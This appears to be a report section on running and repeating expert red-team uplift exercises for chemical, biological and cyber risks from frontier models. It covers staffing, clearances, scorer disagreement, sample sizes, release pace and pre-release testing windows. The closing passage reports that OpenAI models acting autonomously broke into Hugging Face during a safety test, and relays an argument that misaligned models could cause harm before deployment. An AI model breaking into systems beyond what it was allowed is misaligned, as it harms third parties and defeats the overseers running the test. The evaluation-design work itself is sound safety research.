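The last column assumes that the same people must stay for both weeks and that their availability in one week is independent of their availability in the next. It is the most relevant to a release decision, because RAND's 80 hours and METR's test window both equal two working weeks. RAND's teams could spread their hours over a longer period, which a developer with a short window can't do.

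The specialty with the fewest candidates has a large effect on the chance of assembling a full team. With two candidates for each of five seats, that chance is 24% in a given week. It falls to 16% if one seat has only one candidate. Finding a second candidate for that seat brings it back to 24%, while finding a third for one of the other seats raises it only to 18%.

Specialists' calendars aren't independent of each other. If specialists in every field are free in the summer and busy during term, full teams will be possible more often than the calculation suggests, but only at certain times of year. If two biologists go to the same conferences, one is less useful as a substitute for the other. Early booking would help more than either kind of extra recruitment. If organisers fix the dates far enough ahead that each person is 90% likely to be free, one candidate per seat gives a 59% chance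 of a full team and two give 95%. But developers often can't say months in advance when a model will be ready to test.

### Are people or money the constraint?

The METR essay describes a shortage of talent, rather than cost, as the main barrier to more trials, especially of people who are good at operations. Their work includes recruiting participants, getting ethical approval, and keeping staff, equipment and participants on schedule. On a classified joint exercise, they would also have to arrange sponsors and approved rooms and computers, and find substitutes with the right access.

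The argument is convincing for the short term. Another $1.9 million would probably not have made a second trial possible in the summer of 2025, because the four people who had learned to run one were already busy with the first. Extra money also won't cut the wait for a new Top Secret clearance from eight months to two weeks. The government pays somewhat over $5,000 for each one, and more for priority processing.

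The METR essay's argument is less convincing for exercises with experts. Interviewees in a 2026 RAND study named expert time and budgets as constraints, and the two are closely connected because organisers can often pay for more of an expert's time. If participants were paid specialist rates, their time would be by far the largest cost of a trial like Active Site's. The essay accepts that expert teams are harder to recruit and that their success is harder to measure. It also advertises vacancies at Active Site, so its author had a reason to emphasise hiring.

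Governments often struggle to hire AI specialists because they lack the money, or permission to spend it. Top AI researchers can earn seven or eight figures a year, while federal pay stops at six. *Building AI Surge Capacity* concludes that keeping hundreds of specialists on competitive salaries would be prohibitively expensive. At $5,000 each, security clearances for all 50 people in the ten-team budget worked out earlier would add $250,000 to the $800,000 for their time, although the same clearances could serve for later exercises.

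The supply of skilled people therefore limits how many exercises organisers can run this year, and funding strongly affects how many people will be able to run them in a few years. The essay proposes dedicated teams, with AI companies pooling funds or government institutes running the trials. These teams would build up experience only if somebody paid them between exercises as well as during them.

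### What governments and others have tried

In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, NIST's testing centre for AI, set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists founding members including the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Defense Department (including the National Security Agency), the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Their plans included joint risk assessments and red-team exercises. The taskforce was close to a standing pool of experts for multi-specialist exercises, and many of the members' staff would already have had security clearances.

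The task force's current status is unclear. In May 2026, NIST (2026) described it as an active group whose members regularly gave feedback on evaluations. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the 2024 AI memorandum that had given the task force its mandate. The replacement mentions neither the task force nor the Commerce Department, NIST's parent agency, but it directs the NSA and other agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies. These partnerships may include joint red-team exercises and help with vetting staff.

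*Building AI Surge Capacity* put the staff of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at slightly over 20. Even if all of them were suitable specialists with no other work, they would fill four teams of five and leave nobody to grade the plans. The centre took that name in June 2025 and has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September 2026, lists six teams, including one for chemistry and biology and one for cyber security. None was hiring, and all jobs require US citizenship. An earlier NIST notice, *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, had invited a wide range of AI experts to join through several routes.

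The centre's director, Chris Fall, also resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). One of NIST's laboratory directors told CyberScoop that the institute has lost more than 700 positions since the start of 2025.

*NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA has taken a key role in the government's new voluntary model-testing programme, so some of the work may be moving there. The NSA has plenty of cleared cyber specialists. The Energy Department's laboratories have more depth in biology, chemistry and nuclear weapons, and in 2024 the department and Anthropic ran the first evaluation of a leading model in a Top Secret environment. A joint exercise would probably need people from both, and would then face the delays and compartments that separate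 agencies.

*Building AI Surge Capacity* proposes a National AI Reserve Corps for emergencies. Experts would be vetted in advance, keep their ordinary jobs and train together regularly, with employment protections like those of military reservists. They would serve as special government employees, which limits them to 130 days a year but lets them keep their outside salaries. An 80-hour exercise takes ten working days, so the limit would rarely matter. The corps's training sessions could also serve as red-team exercises, and members who had trained together would already have some of the shared language that a new team lacks.

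NSPM-11 ordered something similar, an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government. It gave the Office of Personnel Management 120 days to "initiate efforts" to establish the reserve, so the office could have met the deadline without producing a working pool. Small Wars Journal (2026) calls the idea untested and expects trouble with clearance times, competing private-sector pay and conflicts over intellectual property. A reserve can deal with clearance times by clearing people early, but the pay and intellectual property problems would remain whenever it called someone up.

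Horizon, an organisation that places technical specialists in government, launched an AI Rapid Response Fellowship in June 2026 to move experienced people into federal offices quickly. According to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, some agencies with important AI duties have only a handful of staff working on them, so one more expert can make a real difference. However, a new fellow without a clearance would have to wait for one like everyone else before joining a classified exercise. The fellowship is likely to help sooner with operations, scenario design and unclassified testing.

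### Work that needs no clearance

Much testing falls into that last category. CAISSI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyber attacks, biological misuse and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its draft guidance on measuring uplift is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. Horizon also lists some work at the Energy Department and parts of the Treasury as unclassified. Active Site's laboratory trial and RAND's planning exercise produced useful results without secret information, and organisers of similar studies can recruit foreign nationals and academics who would not get a clearance in time.

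Unclassified exercises leave out whatever only governments know. An unclassified panel might fail a plan because of an obstacle that a state weapons programme solved decades ago, or pass one that the same programme tried and abandoned. If a model produced a detail that matched a classified document, the panel could not recognise it. Unclassified scenarios also rely on public guesses about what real adversaries can do, and intelligence agencies may have better information.

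Organisers can recover part of this by having a team without clearances write the plan and a few cleared experts grade it. For the ten-team exercise, that would cut the number of people who need clearances from more than 50 to perhaps four. However, the graders might be able to give the developer only a score, and the developer would then have to design safeguards without knowing which step worried the graders.

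## Would a second exercise give the same result?

The verdict from a single exercise may partly reflect luck. Other scorers might have marked the same plans differently, and other teams might have written better or worse plans with the same model. The developer will also want to compare the next model with this one, which works only if nothing else important has changed.

### Would other scorers agree?

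Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 shows scorers disagreeing. On the uplift scale of 0 to 4, the biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model meaningfully saves an expert's time. Two of the three chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, which corresponds to 3, while the third gave it 0.

A second panel this small could easily reach a different verdict. The three chemists' median score was 3 and their mean was 2. Suppose, for illustration, that one in three qualified chemists would give this model a 0 and the rest would give it a 3. A new panel of three would then have at least two zeros, and therefore a median of 0, about 26% of the time. That chance falls to 14% with nine chemists and 9% with fifteen.

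The biology ratings look steadier. In April 2026, more than a dozen experts rated an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, on the same scale, and Anthropic also reported a median of 2 for that panel. But the scale may be too coarse to tell the models apart. Biologists who had tested both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated the newer model equal to or below the older one, although Anthropic considers it modestly more capable.

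The ratings helped Anthropic decide that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for a model that could replace a world-leading specialist in developing a new chemical or biological weapon. No expert had yet rated any Anthropic model at 4, the level of a world-leading expert. The red-teamers also found the model weak at original ideas and strategic judgment, and prone to mistakes that only an expert would catch.

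Anthropic had published a rule that it would treat Mythos Preview's ratings as a meaningful sign of CB-2 capability if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, gave the model a 4. The minimum of three prevents one or two enthusiastic scorers from raising a false alarm, but it also makes small panels more likely to miss a real capability. If half of all suitable experts would give a model a 4, well above the one-third threshold, a panel of twelve would meet the rule 93% of the time and a panel of six 66%. A panel of three would meet it only 13% of the time, because all three would have to give a 4. The absence of any 4s is therefore much better evidence for biology than for chemistry.

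Outside reviewers of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that the model probably falls short of the threshold, but objected that the decision relied too heavily on the subjective judgments of a small number of people, possibly fewer than ten, with only three covering chemistry. They also questioned the set-up of one automated test. They wanted Anthropic to enlist more experts and to let an outside organisation check its chemical and biological findings, as it already does for some other risks. A larger panel would make the result depend less on which experts happened to be chosen, while an outside check could catch errors that everyone on Anthropic's panel shares, such as using a scenario that happens to avoid the model's strengths.

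Adding more chemists would not explain why the three disagreed, because the experts rated scenarios they had developed themselves. The chemist who gave a 0 may be a harsh marker, may have picked a harder scenario, or may have been worse at getting help from the model. Anthropic could find out cheaply by asking each chemist to mark the others' transcripts. If the other two also gave that chemist's transcript a 0, the scenario or the session would explain the score. If they gave it a 3, the first chemist was applying a stricter standard.

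Scorers from different fields have a further reason to disagree. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview independently reported that it was most helpful in areas the user knew least about. One of them cautioned that people may miss errors outside their own field. On a joint team, a chemist might therefore praise the model's biology while a biologist found it mediocre, and the organisers would have to decide which rating to use.

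Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) faced this problem on a large scale in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They tested an unreleased model for Amazon with 527 novices, each of whom planned a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack. At least two technical and two operational experts scored each plan without knowing whether the novice had used the model. If two scores differed by 3 points on an 11-point scale, or by 30 percentage points on an estimated likelihood, another expert also scored the plan.

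The technical and operational experts still rated the same biology plans very differently. On average, the technical experts gave the model-assisted plans a 7% chance of delivering the weapon, and the operational experts gave them 25%. For mass casualties, the averages were 2.6% and 19.6%. Gupta and colleagues had set a limit of 4% for mass casualties, based on records of past plots, and they compared it with the lower of the two averages, so the biology plans stayed under the limit. The midpoint of the two averages, about 11%, would have been well over it.

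A good argument for using the lower figure is that a plan fails if its science fails, and operational experts may not spot the scientific errors. But using it also lets the most pessimistic group of scorers decide the result. This problem would be worse with five fields, since the lowest of five uncertain estimates will often be low by chance. Organisers should at least choose the rule before seeing the scores, and publish each field's scores separately.

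*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what developers should publish about their tests. The standard is for benchmarks, but most of its requirements for human scoring apply equally well to exercises. Developers should state how many graders they used, what qualifications the graders had, whether the graders knew which answers came from a model, how the organisers settled disputes, and how closely the graders agreed.

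Agreement is easy to overstate when most plans fail, as they did in RAND's 2023 exercise. One common measure that allows for this is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E),

where A is the share of plans on which two scorers agree and E is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two scorers each pass 10% of the plans and agree on 80% of them. By chance they would agree on 82% (0.9² + 0.1²), so kappa is about −0.11. The 80% sounds respectable, but it consists entirely of plans that both scorers failed. They never passed the same plan, and a developer mainly wants to know which plans would work.

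### Would other teams produce similar plans?

Scores in RAND's exercise varied so much between teams that a repeat with new teams could have turned out quite differently, even if the scorers had agreed perfectly. Separating the model's effect from that variation takes many teams.

Suppose that 20% of teams without the model produce a workable plan, and the organisers want to be able to detect a rise to 50% among teams with it. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and they want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. A standard approximation for the number of teams in each group is

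n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. Here, n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.25) / 0.09, or about 36 teams per group. With two groups and five people in each team, the exercise needs 360 specialists. More cautious versions of the formula give between 39 and 45 teams per group.

The table shows how the requirement changes with the size of the effect. The costs assume 80 hours per person at $200 an hour, as in the earlier budget, and cover only the teams' time.

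| Rise in success rate | Teams per group | Specialists in total | Cost of team time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 35% | 136 | 1,360 | $21.8 million |
| 20% to 50% | 36 | 360 | $5.8 million |
| 20% to 60% | 20 | 200 | $3.2 million |

Joint exercises need so many people because each team of five produces only one plan, which counts as one observation. The same 360 specialists working alone would provide five times as many observations. Organisers could recruit fewer people by putting each expert on several teams, but experts who repeated the scenario would carry ideas from one team to the next.

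The model also affects how similar the plans are. In the trial of Mythos 5, Anthropic found that all five three-person teams chose the same broad class of weapon. Testers of Mythos 5.1 likewise found that it kept returning to the same design however they prompted it. A second exercise might well produce the same kind of plan, but this would mainly show what the model tends to suggest, and a determined adversary could choose a different approach. The details were less consistent, because Mythos 5 gave different estimates of the same quantities in separate sessions. Two equally able teams could therefore work from different numbers.

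*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* shows how little a small study can settle. Ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a particular protein, a common research task. On the first attempt, one of the five people who had only the internet (20%) completed all three days of work, compared with three of the five who also had OpenAI's o1 model (60%). A standard test for small samples gives p = 0.52 for that difference, which is far from significant. By the end of a second attempt, the gap had narrowed, with three of the five in the internet-only group and four of the five in the o1 group having finished. Reliably detecting a rise from 20% to 60% would take about 20 people in each group, four times as many as the study had.

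The Los Alamos researchers acknowledge that their study was too small for statistical conclusions, but they don't think statistical power should be the main goal. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail what participants did at each step, which mistakes they made and how they used the model, and treat these observations as seriously as the numbers. For example, an early version of their study used a model with voice and video, which frequently told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. Even without a significance test, this suggested that novices get stuck when using unfamiliar equipment, and that developers might limit a model's help at that step.

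This is a sensible approach for learning how a model helps or misleads people, and it suits exercises with few teams. If something happens in half of all teams, there is a 94% chance that it will happen at least once in an exercise with four teams. But if only one team in ten finds a way past a serious obstacle, there is a 59% chance that none of five teams will find it, and organisers would need 22 teams for a 90% chance of seeing it. As a rule of thumb, the researchers suggest about 100 people with the model if the adversary is so determined that they have only a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, because such a person might eventually benefit from help that works 1% of the time. Even with 100 people, the chance of seeing that help work at least once is only 63%.

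The researchers also argue that regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer from these studies. That is harder to accept for release decisions. Anthropic had to decide whether Mythos 5.1 crossed the CB-2 threshold, and it would have had to make that choice even with a rich description.

Gupta and colleagues instead set statistical thresholds in advance. They count uplift as material only if some measure of plan quality improves by at least 10% of its scale and the improvement is statistically significant at the 5% level after correcting for testing many measures. The improvement must also appear in two comparisons. In one, people who planned with the model from the start are compared with people who had only ordinary internet access. In the other, people plan without the model for six hours and then revise their plans with it for four more. Each field had three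 groups of 35 to 49 people, and only the radiological plans met all of these criteria.

Fixing the thresholds early makes it harder for a developer to explain away an awkward result. It also shows when a study is too small for its purpose. On RAND's scale of 1 to 9, 10% of the range is 0.8 points, but the RAND exercise could detect only differences of about one point or more. An exercise of that size could miss an improvement that Gupta and colleagues would call material.

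Their test has weaknesses, though. No group spent the extra four hours revising its plans without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day may have come from the additional time. Requiring an improvement in both comparisons gives some protection against this, but then a model that was excellent for starting a plan and useless for revising one would not count. In at least one field, the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions. The test also relies on averages, which one outstanding plan among 45 poor ones would barely change, although that plan could be the most important result of the exercise.

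Small exercises can adopt part of this approach by specifying in advance which single result would matter. Anthropic did this in a trial that gave ten PhD biologists up to 16 hours each to plan a catastrophic scenario with Mythos Preview. Even a single plan would have been treated as notable if the graders judged it credible and substantially improved by the model, and if it stood out from results with earlier models. No plan qualified. This is only limited reassurance, because if one in four such people could produce a qualifying plan, all ten would still fail about 6% of the time.

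### Can organisers rerun the exercise on the next model?

Comparing two models is difficult even when organisers reuse the task. Anthropic asked a group of PhD-level biologists to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure with each of three successive models. Graders checked 18 points at which a mistake would make the whole procedure fail. The protocols averaged 5.6 of these critical failures with Claude Opus 4.5, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. The Opus 4.6 group did worse than the Opus 4.5 group, but each group had only 10 to 12 people, and the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days, while the later groups had three. Anthropic warns that such differences may account for some of the results.

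Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected many examples of this kind for RAND in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (RCTs are randomised controlled trials). In July and August 2025 they interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running uplift studies. The interviewees discussed 16 studies in fields such as biology, cyber security, medicine and software engineering, with a median of 110 participants. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the findings may not reflect how developers run their internal exercises.

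Practitioners described a problem peculiar to AI, which is that the model can change during the study. A researcher preparing a cyber security experiment noticed that a model had begun refusing more requests, although it was nominally the same model. The earlier version was no longer available. If everyone in a trial receives such an update at the same time, the comparison between people with and without the model is still fair, but the result describes a mixture of versions. The comparison is compromised if some participants receive the update before others. Active Site accepted a mixture of versions in its trial, giving participants new models as companies released them.

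The interviewees propose that developers guarantee a fixed version for the whole study. The guarantee has to cover the model and the instructions, filters and tools around it, because a change to any of them can alter the results. McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to state exactly which version they tested. This matters for Mythos 5.1 because the participants in Anthropic's exercises generally used an earlier helpful-only snapshot. Anyone who wanted to repeat the panel would need access to that snapshot, and would learn less from the version that Anthropic sells. But a developer that keeps old helpful-only models available must protect every copy from theft.

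Even if both exercises use the same model, their results may differ because people are getting better at using AI. One interviewee suggested that a novice might gain little from a model, then succeed at the same task after six months of learning how to use one. Another said that this learning alone would make the same group perform differently six months later. Paskov and colleagues report that organisers can test participants' skill with AI before the study, give everyone the same training, or spread skilled users evenly between the groups. These measures make the groups within one study comparable, but they are less help in comparing a group from 2026 with one from 2027, when an ordinary user may be as good as a skilled one was a year earlier.

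Reruns also need new people. One interviewee noted that testing another model would require recruiting a new group, which for a joint exercise means another full set of specialists.

If organisers still have access to the old model, they can partly correct for changes in people by giving it to some of the new teams. Suppose teams using model A average 40 points in 2026, and new teams using model B average 55 in 2027. If a few of the 2027 teams use model A and average 50, then 10 of the 15 points probably came from more skilful users or easier access to information, and 5 from the new model. Five such teams would cost $424,000 at the rates in the earlier budget, and so few teams would give only a rough correction.

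Changes in scoring are much cheaper to detect. The organisers can mix a few plans from the previous exercise into the new batch without telling the scorers which ones they are. If the old plans now receive lower marks, the standard has become stricter. At the same budget's rate of $4,800 a plan, rescoring five old plans would cost $24,000. This would be sensible in almost any rerun, provided the old plans don't obviously show their age.

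The standard of comparison can also change. Anthropic measured the uplift from Mythos Preview against what people could have done with the tools of 2023, when AI models were much weaker. This keeps the baseline the same from one model to the next. If each new model were measured only against slightly older ones, a large total increase could look like a series of small ones, a danger that one of RAND's interviewees compared to slowly boiling a frog. But experts must remember or imagine how they would have worked in 2023, which gets harder every year.

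Thresholds change too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among recent changes to its policy. The panels for Mythos Preview in April and Mythos 5.1 in September used the same rating scale, but the threshold may have been worded differently for each decision. A reader comparing the two decisions should check the threshold's wording as well as the medians.

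Shared task libraries would make reruns easier. RAND's interviewees suggested that several organisations couldSplit the cost of developing a set of standard tasks and consult experts beforehand on how well each task represents the real activity. For a joint exercise, a library could hold complete scenarios with their rubrics and example plans for each score. A second organisation could then run the same exercise with its own specialists, which would be the most direct test of repeatability. The main risk is that tasks become less useful as more people see them, because participants may hear about a scenario in advance and it may end up in a model's training data. A library of misuse scenarios would need tight access controls for safety anyway, and these would also help to limit that exposure.

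Secrecy is a more basic obstacle, because nobody can repeat an exercise without knowing how the organisers ran it. One interviewee complained that developers' reports often leave unclear whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice exam or worked on a long planning exercise. Three of the 16 studies the interviewees discussed were unlikely ever to be published, for commercial or security reasons. Paskov and colleagues propose releasing different amounts of detail to different audiences, with advisory boards of specialists judging what is safe to share. Much of what a second team would need is harmless: the number of participants, their hours, the model version, the rubric and the spread of scores. Developers could publish these and reserve the scenarios and plans for vetted readers.

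## Can exercises keep pace with model releases?

Anthropic launched a new leading model about every six weeks in 2026. If organisers had started a 12-week exercise on the day of a launch, the company would typically have launched two more models before the organisers had a result.

### The 2026 release calendar

The table below covers 16 launches by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It includes each company's leading general-purpose models, plus any others that the company described as close to its best. Most dates come from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) and Google's equivalent page (2026). The dates for the two November launches come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and Riley's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work* (2026).

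| Date in 2026 | Company | Model | Days since the company's last launch | Days since any launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – |
| 19 February | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | – | 14 |
| 5 March | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | – | 14 |
| 16 April | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 | 42 |
| 24 April | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 50 | 8 |
| 19 May | Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89 | 25 |
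| 28 May | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 42 | 9 |
| 9 June | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 | 12 |
| 9 July | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | 76 | 30 |
| 24 July | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 45 | 15 |
| 1 September | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 39 | 39 |
| 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 56 | 2 |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 19 |
| 13 October | Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 147 | 21 |
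| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 48 | 27 |
| 17 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 75 | 8 |

Fable and Mythos share a row because they are the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable, which has strong safeguards, to everyone, and Mythos only to organisations it approves. The table omits GPT-6.2 Sol, which launched alongside Astra, because OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as a model for everyday work.

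The average gap between model releases was 40 days at Anthropic, 64 at OpenAI and 118 at Google, although Google's figure is based on only two gaps. A government institute that tested all three companies' models would have had a new one to test every 19 days.

These averages depend heavily on which models count. If the cheaper Sonnet and Haiku models are included, Anthropic made 12 launches between February and November, and its average gap falls to 25 days. From 22 to 29 September, Anthropic and OpenAI launched five models between them, only one of which is in the table. Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists three more Gemini 4 models, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, that Google had released by 3 December. Counting all three would cut Google's average gap to 57 days or less.

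Testers can't safely ignore cheaper models, because these models soon catch up with recent expensive ones. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 performs at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work, and the two came out three weeks apart.

Public models can also change or disappear during an exercise. Google launched Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August and replaced it eight weeks later, automatically redirecting requests to its successor. A 12-week exercise that began on launch day and used the public version would have changed models two-thirds of the way through. Three days after launching GPT-6 Sol and Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how they processed images and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. The same advice would apply to a red team that had shown either model photographs of laboratory equipment before the fix.

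### How many launches fit into one exercise?

A simple measure of whether exercises can keep up is

R = L / G,

where L is the length of the exercise and G is the average gap between launches. If R is above 1, a newer model will usually arrive before the result does. R is also the average number of exercises that would be under way at once if every new model got its own.

| Launches counted | Average gap | R for a 12-week exercise |
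|---|---|---|
| Google, as in the table | 118 days | 0.7 |
| OpenAI, as in the table | 64 days | 1.3 |
| Anthropic, as in the table | 40 days | 2.1 |
| Anthropic, with Sonnet and Haiku | 25 days | 3.3 |
| All three companies, as in the table | 19 days | 4.4 |

A developer mainly needs the figure for its own models. At Anthropic's release pace, it would usually have two exercises running at once, and sometimes three. Google's figure of 0.7 seems manageable, but it would rise to about 1.5 with the three autumn models included.

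The last row matters to a government or independent organisation that wants to test everyone's models. If each exercise had ten teams of five working full time for two weeks, the tester would need 50 specialists every 19 days. On average, 37 would be at work at any time. The 16 launches would mean filling 800 places. The organisers could keep bringing back the same people only if they kept changing the scenario.

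The next table compares the length of stages in some real studies with the 19-day gap. The rows come from different kinds of study, so they do not add up to a single exercise.

| Stage | Example | Length | Launches in that time, at one every 19 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting a new expert | Average Top Secret clearance for a contractor | 243 days | 12.8 |
| Participants' work | Active Site's laboratory trial | 8 weeks | 2.9 |
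| Participants' work | RAND's planning exercise, up to 80 hours each | 7 weeks | 2.6 |
| Participants' work | Anthropic's virology protocol study, up to 16 hours each | 3 days | 0.2 |
| Scoring meeting | RAND's adjudicators | 2 days | 0.1 |
| Last session to publication | Active Site's laboratory trial | 180 days | 9.5 |

Participants in these studies spent a small part of the total time working with a model or judging plans. RAND's teams, for example, fitted the work around other jobs. Organisers could therefore save a lot of time, without cutting anyone's hours, by booking people full time and having the security review ready to start as soon as scoring ends. A laboratory trial is harder to compress because cells take time to grow and novices take time to learn. According to METR's essay on the Active Site trial, four frontier models launched during the trial, a slightly faster pace than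 the three companies' average in 2026.

Only some stages need the new model. Suppose a 12-week exercise reuses an existing scenario and divides its time as follows.

| Stage | Weeks | Needs the new model? |
|---|---|---|
| Update the scenario, book the teams and test the set-up | 4 | No |
| Install the model and work on elicitation | 1 | Yes |
| Teams write their plans | 2 | Yes |
| Experts score the plans | 2 | Partly |
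| Analysis, write-up and security review | 3 | Partly |

The organisers can do the first four weeks of work with an older model, which leaves eight weeks from first access to the final report. If the developer accepts a provisional verdict as soon as the scores are in, the wait falls to five weeks. If the organisers also book enough scorers to finish in one week, it falls to four weeks, or 28 days. Shortening it much further would mean giving the teams less time or scoring less thoroughly.

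### How much time do testers get?

Four weeks is still more than most outside testers can expect. AI companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its deployment, according to an estimate in the essay published by METR. METR's own window for Claude Opus 5.5 was 10 business days. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks.

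Limited access to the model can also reduce how much testing is possible in the available days. According to Axios, researchers often have to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the developer limits how many requests they can send. They quickly reach the limit, so they can't run large evaluations before the model is released. Ten teams working full time with one model would need a much higher limit than a single evaluator, and the organisers should agree on that limit with the developer before booking anyone.

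Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes both the short windows and the restricted access to evaluators' need to stay on good terms with companies, which give outsiders access voluntarily. An evaluator who insists on eight weeks may get no access at all.

The US government has tried to set a longer window without making it compulsory. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, lets developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before they plan to release them to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump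 Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because of concerns that the draft would make American companies less competitive.

The 12-week human exercise above, including preparation, would fit into the original 90 days with six to spare. After the cut to 30 days, only the compressed version would fit, and only if the teams were ready on the first day. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer could offer ten and still count as taking part.

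The order concerns only cyber capabilities. It directs officials to develop a classified set of cyber tests, and the director of the NSA uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A model with ordinary hacking ability might never qualify, even if it were exceptionally good at chemistry. A White House official said that officials had finished the voluntary testing framework by its early August deadline and were discussing next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Such tests can be much quicker than a team exercise, which may be one reason 30 days seemed enough.

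The order's 30-day review may not be enough even for cyber risks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review could miss risks if it is too short, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow or if major developers decline to take part. It also notes that the order provides no new money. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside check. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres such as MITRE, which already have secure facilities and technical staff, but concedes that this would take extra time. If those assessors had to finish within the same 30 days, everyone else would have less time.

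The order's window closes before trusted partners receive the model, and the public may not receive it until well after that. According to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos Preview to a few organisations since early April and released a public model of the same class on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company had previously considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a disruptive model. Restricted access lasted about nine weeks, long enough for the illustrative exercise, which needs the model for eight. A result from that period would have concerned Mythos Preview rather than Fable 5, but it could still have helped Anthropic decide which safeguards the public version needed.

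Testing can also continue after release. Earlier agreements gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service. An exercise that finishes after launch can still lead to stronger safeguards, provided the developer has agreed in advance to act on late results.

### Who gets to test first?

Testers have even less time if they have to take turns. In September 2026 the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the UK's AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them, *Politico* reported. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects the request with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which all launched on 22 September. The institute has typically tested models before public release. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic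 had declined to submit a model to the institute. Neither company had responded to Kelly's questions before the article appeared.

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told *Politico* that the companies are American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. There is also a security argument for the policy, since each additional organisation with early access is another place a model or a dangerous finding could leak from.

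Testing in sequence takes longer, though. If US agencies use the full 30 days and the British institute then needs 10 business days, testing takes about 44 days, longer than the average gap between Anthropic's launches. If they worked at the same time, they would finish in 30. If a developer won't delay its launch by six weeks, the second tester will have access only to the public version, with its safeguards in place.

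The dispute also affects staffing, because the two governments would find it difficult to share scarce specialists or split a scenario between them if one could start only after the other had finished.

### Is the release date the right deadline?

Some evaluators think that testing just before release comes too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argued on X that public deployment is no longer the important barrier to harm, because a capable model with bad goals could do damage during training or internal tests. Axios reported his argument in the week after OpenAI's models, acting autonomously, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. Testing those models just before release would have been too late to prevent the break-in.

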